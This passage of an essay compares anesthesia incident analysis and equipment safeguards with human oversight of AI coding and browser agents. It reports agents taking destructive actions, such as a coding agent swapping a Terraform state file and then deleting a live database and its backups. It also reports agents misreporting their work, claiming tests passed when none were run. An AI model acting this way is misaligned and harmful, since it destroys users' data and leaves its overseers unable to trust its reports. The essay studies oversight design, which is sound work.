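AI developers, researchers and governments have begun collecting incidents too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) is the most detailed guide to investigating them. It sorts causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and the harness around the model. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as a vague instruction or a tool with more access than the job needs. "Cognitive errors" are flaws in the agent's behavior, divided into observation, understanding, decision-making and the execution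 of actions. The term is a convenience and does not imply that agents think as people do.

For each kind of cause, the framework specifies the evidence an investigator would need, including logs of all the model's inputs and outputs, records of changes to the system, and details of each tool and its state before and after the agent used it.

The framework borrows from human-factors research but barely covers the human supervisor. Its list of causes includes an agent's failure to notice relevant information, but not a supervisor's failure to notice something or a screen that makes it hard to see. The recommended logs do cover results returned to the user, so investigators would have some of the evidence they need. They could easily fill the gap by asking the same four questions of the supervisor, namely what this person observed, understood, decided and did.

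Public databases contain less information. The main ones rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, so they lack activity logs, as Ezell and colleagues point out. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) is typical. It lists the agent's name, the 30-hour outage, the industries, the affected groups and the types of harm, but it doesn't record whether the agent asked anyone before deleting the database, which someone studying supervision would want to know.

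Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, built a collection specifically for agents. They searched 17 kinds of source, merged duplicates and ended up with 487 records, each backed by a quotation. They code who or what acted, how the event became public, how much autonomy the agent was exercising, what set it off, which safeguards the source mentions and whether anyone suffered real harm. (Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose.)

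In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources give no information on whether a safeguard worked, and none establishes what tool access the agent had. The registry also has no field for what the supervisor saw. Among the records in which a generative AI agent acted, only 25 involved an agent that needed a person's approval. Most of those were vulnerabilities or demonstrations that researchers had disclosed. Two were events from actual use, which is too few to show much about approval fatigue.

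The registry also contains very few near misses. It has 92 records of safety failures with no attacker involved, the category closest to an anesthetic mishap, and 87 of them ended in real harm. In the Australian anesthetists' collection, near misses outnumbered harmful incidents. Agents surely have near misses often, but a developer who rejects an agent's bad command has no reason to report it publicly.

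Regulation won't do much to correct this. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for monitoring AI near misses. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, which it defines mainly by harm that has already happened. California's law covers certain events before harm occurs, such as a frontier model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, but it doesn't cover events such as a tired engineer almost approving a deletion.

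The OECD's proposed reporting framework comes closest to covering the supervisor's role, since its possible causes include "overreliance" and "human error". But these are conclusions, and a reporter can tick "overreliance" without recording what the person relied on or what else was on the screen. An investigator would need that evidence to check the conclusion.

### One accident on a coding sheet

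An accident from February 2026 shows what a fuller record could look like, because the supervisor, Alexey Grigorev, described it twice. Grigorev, who runs a free online course community, wrote about it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (Grigorev, 2026). He described it again in *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview on the site of Rootly, a company that sells incident-management software.

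Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a new website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform records what it has built in a state file, and its "destroy" command deletes what is listed there. Grigorev put the new site into the same Terraform setup as his existing course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised him to keep them separate.

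Grigorev had recently changed laptops and left Terraform's state file, which lists the resources it manages, on the old one. Without that list, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started building it all again. Grigorev saw a suspiciously long list of new resources and stopped the process, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to delete only those.

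While the agent worked, Grigorev copied over an archive containing the old state file and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, so Terraform's list now described the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then proposed to finish the cleanup with "destroy", since Terraform had created the resources. That seemed logical to him, so he let it run. It deleted the live database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the network and the automatic backups.

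The sheet below uses the factors that Cooper's group reported, with added rows for the agent and for what the supervisor saw.

| Category | Coding |
|---|---|
| Human error | Let "destroy" run without checking what was on Terraform's list |
| Equipment failure | None known; Terraform and AWS carried out the commands |
| Agent error | Installed a state file that Grigorev had offered for comparison, then ran "destroy" on it |
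| Equipment design | One command could delete everything, and deleting the database also deleted its backups |
| Experience | Ample; he teaches Terraform |
| Familiarity with equipment | Did not know that the backups would go with the database |
| Communication | He and the agent had different ideas of what the archive was for |
| Haste or lack of precaution | Had turned off permission prompts and rejected the advice to separate the projects |
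| Distraction | Was fetching files from another computer and half-watching the website |
| What the supervisor saw | A message proposing "destroy", with a plausible reason; unknown whether he also had a list of what it would delete |
| Detection | The course website stopped loading, after the deletion |
| Outcome | Outage of about 24 hours; AWS recovered the database from a hidden copy |
| Prevention | Separate projects, deletion protection, independent backups, manual review of destructive commands |

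Grigorev writes that the incident was his fault, and the first row of the sheet supports this. However, the rows on experience and familiarity make greater care a less convincing remedy. He knew Terraform well enough to teach it, but he did not notice a file swap, and he did not know a rule about backups because he had never needed it.

News coverage can also leave out the decisive step. Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but "destroy" should have deleted only the newly created resources if the laptop's own state file had still been in place. The cleanup became a disaster because that file had been swapped. A database built from press reports would probably record the wrong cause.

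Sorting incidents by prevention strategy, as Cooper's group suggested, links this accident to the one at PocketOS. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, PocketOS used a different coding tool and a different cloud company, yet one request there also erased the backups along with the database. The agents' mistakes may have had little in common, but storing backups beyond the agent's reach would have limited the damage in both cases. Two accidents are enough to suggest this remedy, but too few to estimate how often it would be needed.

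### What logs and replay add

Grigorev's two accounts differ on the most important detail, whether the agent asked before running the destructive command. In his post, the agent announces, "I will do a terraform destroy". In the interview, he remembers it asking, "how about I just run terraform destroy?" The difference matters because a supervisor has to interrupt an announced action but only has to answer a question. He had turned off permission prompts, so the harness would not normally have paused for him in either case. If the agent asked and he said yes, a clearer question might have helped. If it went ahead without an answer, he needed a forced pause before any destructive command.

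Claude Code's session file would probably settle the matter. If complete, it would show the agent's exact words, the time between the message and the command, the step at which the agent replaced the state file, and whether Terraform printed the list of things it was about to delete. Terraform normally prints that list and waits for a typed "yes", but Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips the wait. The list may have scrolled past while he was busy with the other computer.

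Replay can mean showing an investigator the supervisor's screen as it changed, or running the agent again from the same point. Investigators can rerun an agent a hundred times, which anesthesia investigators could never do with a patient's operation. The reruns would help them judge whether the agent's behavior was a standing hazard, as it would seem if it proposed "destroy" in 60 of 100 runs, or whether Grigorev was unlucky, as he would seem if it did so only once. Rerunning the agent requires a copy of the cloud setup and, as Ezell and colleagues note, the same model version and settings. Developers also delete records. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and, under agreements with some approved customers, stored nothing.

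Logs could also supply the missing denominator. A company that records every permission prompt can count how many its staff saw, how many they refused and how long they took to answer. It can also search for probable near misses, such as refused deletions, sessions someone interrupted, and files someone restored soon after an edit. None of this depends on anyone's willingness to report. But automatic detection has limits. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

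### What only an interview can recover

A log can show that a warning appeared in the terminal but not that anyone read it. It can record a supervisor's refusal but not whether the supervisor had spotted a danger or just changed plans. In Grigorev's case, no log would show that he was looking at another computer, or that "destroy" seemed safe to him because he believed Terraform's list still held only the duplicates. He supplied both details himself, and they suggest that the interface should have displayed a conspicuous notice that the state file had changed.

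An interviewer should probably take the person's account before showing them the log, because people who have seen the record tend to remember what it shows. They can then go through the log together and stop wherever it differs from the account. A difference isn't necessarily a lie or a lapse. If a supervisor is sure that no warning appeared but the log contains one, the interviewer has learned that people can miss that warning.

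People will need protection before they agree to this. Grigorev was his own boss and could publish without risking his job, but one commenter still advised him to "put the shovel down sooner". An employee who nearly approved a disastrous command has more to lose. Australian-style anonymity is hard to offer because the log that makes the interview useful usually identifies the supervisor. Confidentiality is more realistic. Someone outside the supervisor's chain of command would conduct the interview, remove the name and pass on only the coded incident. The employer would also have to promise, and convince staff, that it won't search the logs afterwards to identify the supervisor.

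## Displays that misreport and stop buttons that do not stop

When Grigorev let his agent run "destroy", he was mistaken about what was on Terraform's list, and he noticed nothing on his screen that revealed the mistake. Anyone who supervises automatic equipment depends on feedback, meaning a display that matches what the machine is doing. A screen full of readings gives no feedback if it would look the same whether or not the machine was working.

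Anesthetists had this problem with a computerized drug pump, and the researchers who investigated it developed five design principles that can be tried on AI agents.

### The pump that ran with its power off

An infusion device, or pump, feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Heart surgery often calls for drugs that act and wear off quickly, so anesthetists set up several pumps before the operation. Cook and Woods were already studying anesthetists at work when they heard informally about an incident with one of these pumps. They reconstruct the incident in *A Tale of Two Stories*.

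A patient's blood pressure was rising, so an anesthetist started a pump to deliver a drug that would lower it. The pump sounded an alarm and displayed a message that nothing was flowing. An anesthesiologist checked the tubing, found the valves between the pumps and the patient closed, and opened them all. By then the pressure had come down, so nobody restarted the pump, and the team believed the infusion had never begun.

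The blood pressure kept falling until it was unacceptably low. The team injected other drugs to raise it and looked over the row of pumps. The display showed that the pump for the pressure-lowering drug was not running, but they pressed its OFF button anyway. They noticed only later, while preparing another infusion, that the drug's bag, which had been full, was empty.

Someone had misassembled the pump so that the drug could run through it without any limit. The closed valves had hidden the mistake, and opening them, a sensible response to the alarm, released the drug. The display and alarms did not indicate any flow. The team couldn't see it either, because the pump's sensor covered the drip chamber and foil covered the bag to protect the drug from light. The OFF button cut the power but did not close the tube. The team's quick treatment spared the patient lasting harm.

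### Operator error, until it happened to a senior colleague

The manufacturer and the hospital's senior anesthetists blamed the incident on operator error. One comment was "you can't make devices completely idiotproof". Many colleagues knew the pump had quirks but trusted their own skill and vigilance to protect them. One had a private routine of running all the pumps at a high rate into a garbage pail before the patient arrived, to make sure they worked.

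Exactly a week later there was a second near miss, this time with a senior anesthesiologist using the pump. The team realized the pump was causing the patient's strange blood pressure. Its screen was blank, yet it was still delivering the drug, which everyone had thought impossible. The researchers took the pump away in that state. With a video recorder running and the manufacturer's representative present, they varied the setup of another pump of the same type until it did the same thing.

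They then watched anesthetists set up and use the pumps, and tested the device in an engineering laboratory. Some alarms had more than one possible meaning, and the display did not reveal some of the pump's operating modes. The pump measured flow by counting drops, and sideways movement could carry drops out of the detector's path. So while staff wheeled a patient to intensive care, the pump might block the flow and then try to restart it without their knowing.

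In a brief report to the US regulator, the manufacturer mentioned a "custom" setup, stated that the device had worked as designed, and implied that the user had behaved erratically. The device may well have worked as designed, but that doesn't rule out an error induced by the design. The researchers also searched incident-reporting systems for similar cases and found nothing useful, because the entries lacked the detail needed to compare cases.

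After the second incident, anesthetists began to blame the pump's interface and report more problems with it. The researchers investigated two more incidents soon after they happened, making four in all. The bench test is stronger evidence than any of the four incidents because it proved that the pump could deliver a drug with a blank screen, whoever was operating it. The hospital used the pump less afterwards. Few hospitals could count on getting a second story of this quality, because the investigation took nearly nine months and the participants donated their time.

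### Five principles turned into tests

The team then redesigned the interface to correct these faults. Cook and Woods report no trial of the new version in surgery, so the principles rest on a careful diagnosis of the old pump, without proof that the new one prevented incidents. This makes it more important to state the principles for agents in a testable form.

| Principle for the pump | Test for an oversight interface |
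|---|---|
| Show actual activity against intended activity | Plant sessions in which the agent's message contradicts the log, such as a claim that tests passed when none ran. The display must flag each mismatch, and supervisors must notice. |
| Show behavior over time, for people who look only at intervals | Send the supervisor away for half an hour. Within two minutes of returning, they must be able to state what the agent changed and what is still running. |
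| Allow a smooth change to manual control | Have the supervisor take over at a random step, do some work and hand back. The agent must do nothing in between, and afterwards must not undo or repeat that work. |
| Provide one direct, visible control that stops the flow | Press stop at random moments, then inspect the affected computers and accounts, not just the display. Nothing the agent started may still be running. |
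| Support several devices at once | Run several agents and make one misbehave. The supervisor must find and stop the right one, and must also have a way to stop them all. |

The time limits in the table are only examples, since a safe limit depends on how quickly the agent can do damage. For the last principle, the pump's designers made the case slim so that pumps could fit side by side, and designed a stand that lined up each pump with its own bag. An interface for several agents similarly needs to show which files and accounts each agent is changing.

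"Intended activity" is harder to define for an agent than for a pump, which has a set rate. *Atlas* (2026) is based partly on interviews with 12 researchers and engineers who used coding agents daily or almost daily, for runs lasting from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. The interviewees reported that even written plans did not fully specify the choices their agents made. A display that compares actions with the plan will therefore miss bad choices that the plan did not cover.

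### When the agent writes its own display

Engineers decided what the pump's screen would show, but an agent itself writes much of what its supervisor reads, especially the final message describing what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the harness's logs in 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, the message mentioned about one action in eleven. Most of that omission is unavoidable, because the typical session contained 59 actions and a message covering all of them would be as long as the log.

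Claims that no action supports are more dangerous. In one message, the agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through the test files but never running them. In another, the agent reported that it had sent its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no such command. A human coder checked 99 claims and found no supporting action for 63. That isn't the error rate for agents in general, because the sample included only claims that simple matching rules could not settle. The language model that judged the rest agreed poorly with the human coder, so the study gives no reliable overall rate.

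When an agent followed its plan, its message tended to match the log, but the further it departed from the plan, the more the message resembled the plan instead. The pump's display had likewise matched the team's instructions while the drug ran into the patient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed outcome that no logged action checked. An interface that did this would flag "All tests pass" in the first test in the table.

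Supervisors often accept such claims. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that works in a web browser. In the first, one participant ordered a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. The agent's list of its actions showed three items going into the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In another task, working out the savings from an annual aquarium pass, the agent couldn't find the youth price in six runs and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed.

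For their third study, the researchers built a new display that listed the task's requirements, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each to the evidence. Participants judged 77% of results correctly with it and 73% with the old display, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. When they correctly spotted a wrong result, they took an average of 230 seconds, compared with 271 with the old display. But when they accepted a wrong result, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old display. The confidence estimate is imprecise, but the increase has a plausible explanation. The researchers had filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so the new display was easier to read but no more accurate, and it showed a green check mark next to false claims.

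A study of blood testing described in *A Tale of Two Stories* suggests another reason clearer displays may not improve accuracy. Laboratory technicians had to identify antibodies in patients' blood with a computer's help. They did better when they solved the problem and the computer criticized their method than when the computer solved it and they checked the answer, although the computer had the same knowledge both times. Cook and Woods think a proposed answer narrows the possibilities people consider. Supervising an agent usually means checking its answer, so a clearer display may help a supervisor understand the agent's work without making them much better at questioning it.

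Even a truthful display can mislead if it covers too little. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had warned everyone that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail, but when the checks missed the fault, they handed in 43 of 71 programs with it still there. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

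Participants seem to have stayed alert only briefly after a visible failure. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty. If the effect is real, supervisors can't rely on an agent's occasional obvious mistakes to keep them watchful.

### Help that arrives at the wrong moment

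A display can be accurate and still make the work harder. In *Adapting to New Technology in the Operating Room* (1996), Cook and Woods followed the introduction of a computerized monitoring system, which combined and automated functions in new ways, through 22 heart and chest operations. The anesthetists had a series of problems with it, and the extra mental and physical work tended to fall when they were already busiest, a pattern called clumsy automation. The anesthetists adapted the system and changed how they did their own jobs, much as their colleague did with the garbage pail. Observing one system in 22 operations can't show how common the problem is, but designers can look for it where users have made workarounds like these.

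An agent is clumsy in this sense if it leaves its supervisor alone while the work is easy, then presents a long log and an urgent question when something breaks. Supervisors who have been doing other work are least able to cope with that. *Calm Agent* (2026) proposes a partial remedy in which people see the same view of the task whether the agent asks for attention or they check unprompted, so they don't have to work out a new screen each time.

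*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a fuller version with 30 participants. Each did arithmetic while an agent, instructed to make two mistakes in every column, filled in a spreadsheet of students' scores. Sidekick added a small window whose color showed how the agent was doing. A second model set the color by comparing screenshots from before and after each action and judging whether the action had achieved its purpose. The window turned yellow after more than three failures in a row, and the system paused the agent after more than eight. When participants returned to the spreadsheet, they got a narrated replay of the agent's actions.

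With Sidekick, an average of 1.31 errors remained in the spreadsheet, compared with 2.51 for an ordinary chat window and 2.32 for a text summary in a window that never changed color. Participants did not spend significantly more time watching the agent, and they did no worse at arithmetic. One participant said the unchanging window "made it seem everything was fine". However, Sidekick's advantage over the ordinary chat window in total score was not statistically significant, and some people found Sidekick distracting.

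Sidekick comes closest to the first two principles, because a source other than the agent's own account determines the window's color. But one wrong score would not count as several failures in a row, so the window could stay green while the agent failed a student who had passed. The replay may have produced much of the effect, but the researchers tested all the features together, so their results can't show how much it contributed.

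*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly people could look things up in the record of a long run. Eight participants answered questions in 90 seconds on average with 93% accuracy using the new interface, compared with 145 seconds and 80% accuracy using an existing dashboard. The quiz questions included where to find the relevant information. A returning supervisor must first work out what to ask, which is the harder part of the second test.

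AgentGUI can show a whole team of agents, but participants studied one finished run at a time, and the researchers left live steering of several agents for future work. The first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had people run three tasks at once, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. Nobody did the same tasks one at a time for comparison, so running them together may not have caused the errors. Neither study shows whether a supervisor can pick out one misbehaving agent among several.

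### Taking over, and stopping everything

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, in which the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user controls the task directly. Products already offer both. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes the "Take Over" button in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser. The button let the user type and click on the agent's computer. Before the agent resumed, Operator prompted the user to write down what they had changed. The agent needed that information, but a user who has just intervened in a hurry may leave something out. The software could fill some of the gaps by recording the changes.

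A newer approach lets the user go back to the point where the agent went wrong, which several of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants asked for. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, a tool that draws the agent's run as a diagram and lets the user start a new branch from an earlier step with added instructions. The evidence includes three examples from expert users' own projects. A new branch replaces the agent's later decisions but, like Claude Code's file snapshots, can't reverse what the agent did to remote systems.

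People also have to notice a problem before they can use any of these controls. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's success at stepping in once a problematic action was visible did not improve as much. Screen layout may be part of the difficulty. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants said they switched back and forth between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

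The stop button has had much less testing. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode in ChatGPT, it promised users that they could interrupt, take over or stop a task at any point. Passi and Singh (2026) object in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a pause button doesn't help users who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. A stop button can also fail when users do know to press it. The pump's users suspected the right device and pressed the right button, but the drug kept flowing.

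An agent's stop button could fail in the same way as the pump's OFF button. Suppose a supervisor presses stop after the agent has started a long database job on a remote server and handed part of its work to a second agent. If the button only prevents the first agent from making another tool call, the job and the second agent will keep running while the screen shows that everything has stopped.

Stopping everything instantly can also do harm. Grigorev's trouble began when he interrupted Terraform partway and had to clean up what it had already built. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* discusses whether an interrupted agent should abort at once or finish its current step, and how to undo recent actions safely. The fourth test should therefore also require the display to list, after a stop, what finished, what was left incomplete and what nobody can reverse.

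The published evaluations of Sidekick and AgentGUI did not test what was still running after someone pressed stop. This is surprising, because checking it needs no human participants. An engineer could write a script that triggers the stop thousands of times at different points in a run and counts the processes left over. The evaluations also did not measure whether an agent repeated or undid a person's work after the person took over and handed back control.

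### Does showing more simply overwhelm people?

The obvious objection is that supervisors already have too much to read. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that answered a question about which two US presidential birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to name two cities. Few people would use such a system if they had to read all those messages, and a supervisor who tried would probably miss the one that mattered.

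Passi and Singh reply that displays should be "actionable, not exhaustive", showing the few cues that let someone recognize a failure while there is still time to act. They saw an example in a biology laboratory that was testing agents on recordings of walking flies. The lead researcher looked first at a simple plot of the front legs, which he could check at a glance without reading any code. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong.

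In the same example, a selective display could miss a labeling error. If the agent moved data between two programming languages that number frames differently, every label could shift by one frame while the plot still looked right. Choosing the right cues takes knowledge of the particular work and how it usually fails, so a general-purpose product can't supply all of them.

Some cues, such as a flag on irreversible commands, are useful in almost any task. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection, only 1,148 of 355,942 actions (0.3%) matched a pattern for such commands, which include forced overwrites and mass deletions. A display could show them all prominently without overwhelming the reviewer. The pattern would need regular additions, since the command types they mention don't include Terraform's "destroy". For reversible work, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends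 letting the agent finish a logical unit and then showing all the changes together, which makes related actions easier to judge.

The objection is right about quantity, but the pump's display showed the team a short, clear message that was wrong: nothing was flowing. A selective display for agents would fail in the same way if it summarized the agent's own report. It should draw the little it shows from the harness's log, or from the files and accounts the agent has changed.

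## Safeguards built into equipment, and the checklists and drills behind them

Many safeguards on an anesthetic machine work without anyone watching, whereas even an accurate display helps only if someone looks at it in time. These engineered safeguards are physical or software features that make a dangerous action impossible or limit its effect. Safety engineers generally prefer them to warnings, and prefer warnings to telling people to be careful. They call this ranking the hierarchy of controls.

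Haller's *Improving patient safety in medicine* ranks safety measures in five levels, starting with the most effective. The first is removing the hazard. Anesthetists did this in childbirth by numbing the mother with an injection near the spine instead of making her unconscious, which reduced the risk of her inhaling stomach contents. The other levels, in order, are safeguarding technologies, warnings and alarms, training and procedures, and protective equipment, such as tape to keep a patient's eyelids closed. Kelly, Frerk and colleagues use a similar ranking in *Human factors in anaesthesia* and argue that training cannot make up for poor equipment.

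Kelly and colleagues rank their levels by expected rather than measured effectiveness. The reasoning is that someone has to notice, understand and act on a warning every time, whereas a plug that doesn't fit the wrong socket works even when the anesthetist is tired. That is plausible, but it assumes that the plug is intact and that the socket is connected to the right pipe.

### Connectors, a knob and linked controls

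The mount for each gas cylinder has two pins that fit matching holes on the cylinder. Subrahmanyam and Mohan (2013), in *Safety features in anaesthesia machine*, give the pin positions as 2 and 5 for oxygen, 3 and 5 for nitrous oxide, and 1 and 5 for air. Hoses from the wall use fittings of a different diameter for each gas.

In *Thin Air*, Gaba (2004) recalls asking for an oxygen cylinder to move a critically ill patient. The nurse complained that the regulator wouldn't fit, and the cylinder turned out to hold carbon dioxide. Another time, someone brought him a carbon dioxide cylinder with a carbon dioxide regulator already attached. The pins matched, and he caught the mistake only because he noticed the tank was gray.

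The protection also ends at the flowmeter. Each flowmeter that plugs into the wall is specific to one gas, but the tubing from it to the patient's mask fits any flowmeter. In the case Gaba discusses, staff gave a woman with failing lungs compressed air instead of oxygen until a respiratory therapist noticed.

People can also disable a connector. *Gas Delivery Mistakes Continue to Kill* (Morell, 2002) reports two deaths in New Haven, Connecticut, after someone removed an index pin from an oxygen flowmeter, so staff could plug the flowmeter into a nitrous oxide outlet. According to the University of Florida's *Observations and Consequences of a Hypoxic O2 Pipeline Condition* (2002), staff may have attributed the first death, on a Friday, to old age. They found the problem only after a younger patient died the following Tuesday.

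The oxygen knob is a weaker safeguard because it only makes a mistake less likely. Whitcher (1990), in *Features of Modern Anesthesia Machines*, describes a wider, fluted version of the knob Calverley's hospital improvised. US machines put the oxygen flowmeter on the right and British machines put it on the left, so an anesthetist who moves between the two countries can identify the knob by its shape but not by its position.

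Linked controls go further and prevent some dangerous settings. On older machines, an anesthetist could set oxygen and nitrous oxide independently and give a patient no oxygen. In November 2000, a doctor at Newham Hospital in London was trying to resuscitate a three-year-old girl and mistakenly gave her pure nitrous oxide, and she died. Subrahmanyam and Mohan note that a guard on the machine would have prevented it.

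The guard links the flows of oxygen and nitrous oxide so that oxygen makes up at least about 25% of the mixture. Whitcher describes two designs. In one, the nitrous oxide stops increasing at the limit, and in the other, turning it up further also turns up the oxygen. A separate device, the fail-safe, cuts the nitrous oxide if the oxygen supply loses pressure.

Both devices depend on the oxygen pipe containing oxygen. They respond to pressure, so if the pipe carries nitrous oxide, they work normally while the patient suffocates (Dosch and Tharp, *The Anesthesia Gas Machine*, 2026). *The Anesthesia Gas Machine* cites the death of an eight-year-old in the United States as recently as 2024, after a three-minute biopsy. Medical journals may miss many such cases. *Fatal errors in nitrous oxide delivery* (2007) reports that a search of press archives in Germany, Austria and Switzerland found six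 deaths in two and a half years that were almost certainly due to nitrous oxide, while an earlier search of the medical literature had found only a few case reports in 30 years.

A patient can also run short of oxygen even when the machine is delivering the correct gases. If the anesthetist sets a flow of one liter of air a minute, the patient uses oxygen faster than the machine replaces it, and the concentration can fall to 12% in about two minutes. The linked controls don't prevent this, because they regulate only the ratio of oxygen to nitrous oxide entering the circuit. Some newer machines measure the oxygen the patient is inhaling and override the anesthetist's settings if it drops too low.

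### Why a disconnection alarm can miss a disconnection

When a ventilator is running, pressure in the breathing circuit rises and falls with each breath. The usual disconnection alarm sounds if the pressure doesn't periodically reach a set level. It is of little use when patients breathe for themselves, because the pressure doesn't rise and fall in the same way. APSF's *The Elusive Disconnect Alarm Examined* points out that the pressure may also keep varying after a tube disconnects if something blocks its open end.

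An alarm's threshold also affects whether it detects a disconnection. In tests of one type of circuit, a complete disconnection still left a pressure of 9.6 centimeters of water at the ventilator because the tubing resisted the flow. The alarm didn't sound because its preset threshold was 9.2. With another type of tubing, the pressure fell to 5.5 and the alarm worked. Neither the first tubing nor the alarm was broken, but using them together was dangerous.

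The disconnect alarm also sounds for leaks, wrong ventilator settings and breathing tubes that have slipped out. That makes it useful, but the anesthetist still has to find the cause. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation suggested dropping the name.

### Malpractice claims before and after

The American Society of Anesthesiologists' Closed Claims Project, which collects insurers' files on finished malpractice claims, provides some evidence about whether these changes reduced harm. *Adverse Anesthetic Outcomes Arising from Gas Delivery Equipment* (Caplan 1997) found that 72 of the project's 3,791 claims (2%) involved such equipment. The incidents occurred between 1962 and 1991, and 76% ended in death or permanent brain damage. Misuse accounted for 75% of the claims and equipment failure for 24%. The most common problem, in 35% of the claims, was a disconnected or wrongly assembled breathing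 circuit. Reviewers judged that monitors, or better use of them, could have prevented 78% of the injuries.

A 2013 update of the analysis covered only claims involving general anesthesia. Gas delivery equipment accounted for 4% of these claims in the 1970s, 3% in the 1980s, and 1% in both the 1990s and 2000 to 2011. The 40 equipment claims since 1990 were also less severe, with 38% resulting in death or severe brain damage, about half the earlier proportion. None involved a disconnected breathing circuit.

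Most of the remaining claims still involved mistakes by the people using the equipment. The University of Detroit Mercy notes that the update found provider error in 85% of claims, including seven that also involved an equipment failure. In each of the five ventilator claims, someone had paused the ventilator, for example to reposition the patient, and nobody had turned it back on. Four patients died and the fifth suffered severe brain damage. In four of the five cases, someone had disabled the alarms or disconnected the monitors. The researchers suggested a button that pauses the ventilator for only a limited time, so that staff would not need the off switch for short interruptions.

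Another 11 claims arose when staff gave patients extra oxygen outside the operating room. In several, staff improvised a connection that let oxygen into the patient's lungs but not back out. In two others, they used a cylinder of carbon dioxide instead of oxygen, and both patients died. The safeguards built into anesthesia machines didn't protect these patients because they weren't connected to an anesthesia machine.

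We would expect this decline if the safeguards worked, but it can't show how much they contributed. Claims files, like incident reports, don't include the total number of anesthetics given, and training and monitoring improved over the same decades. Caplan also found no significant difference in timing between the equipment claims up to 1991 and those for other breathing problems. The disappearance of disconnection claims is stronger evidence because it concerns one specific accident, though better circuits, alarms and monitors could all have helped.

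### Checks before use and practice in simulators

Checking the machine before each patient is a lower level of the hierarchy, but it also protects the levels above. *Failure of a “foolproof” pin-index medical pipeline system* describes a Japanese hospital where the wall sockets were metal blocks that accepted several kinds of gas hose. A plastic cover with pins made each socket specific to a single gas. During a routine morning check, an anesthesiologist found that the cover had fallen off the oxygen socket. Without the check, an inexperienced colleague could have plugged in the wrong hose.

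A full check can also reveal crossed pipes. The 1993 US checklist included flushing the circuit with oxygen and confirming that the monitor read above 90%. However, it allowed a shorter check between patients, and no check beforehand can catch a change during an operation. The University of Florida describes a case at a military hospital where an orderly opened a new "oxygen" cylinder during operations. The supplier had filled it with argon, and several patients died.

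APSF's *Sources of Morbidity and Mortality From Conventional Machines* reports that clinicians often check their machines badly or not at all. In one study, trainee anesthesiologists completed at best 81% of a checkout despite extensive instruction. Knowing how the machine worked did not make clinicians better at finding faults that researchers had planted.

Newer machines automate much of the checking but cannot detect every bad connection. In *Unexpected abnormal positive pressure due to misconnection of excess gas tube*, Kitaura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2023) describe a case in which staff had run the automatic check, yet pressure in the circuit began rising uncontrollably soon after they started ventilating the patient. Reviewers in the 2013 claims update thought a proper check would have prevented 35% of the equipment claims. These included none of the ventilator claims, because the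 ventilators had been working before someone switched them off.

Gaba is skeptical of procedures that rely on people to check each other, such as having two people verify a bag of blood. Haste and complacency weaken these checks, and each person may assume that the other is doing the real checking.

Simulator training lets anesthetists practice emergencies they may never have seen. Kelly and colleagues report that it improves understanding of situation awareness, or the grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Haller cites a study suggesting that better teamwork skills could halve complications after difficult births. These findings support practicing as a team, but they are not direct evidence that simulator training prevents gas-delivery accidents. The evidence for some surgical checklists is stronger, since Kelly and colleagues credit them with reducing complications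 when staff use them consistently and as designed.

### The same hierarchy for AI agents

Most levels have a reasonably close equivalent in software.

| Level | Anesthesia | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Avoid general anesthesia where possible | Work on a copy, with no route to the live system |
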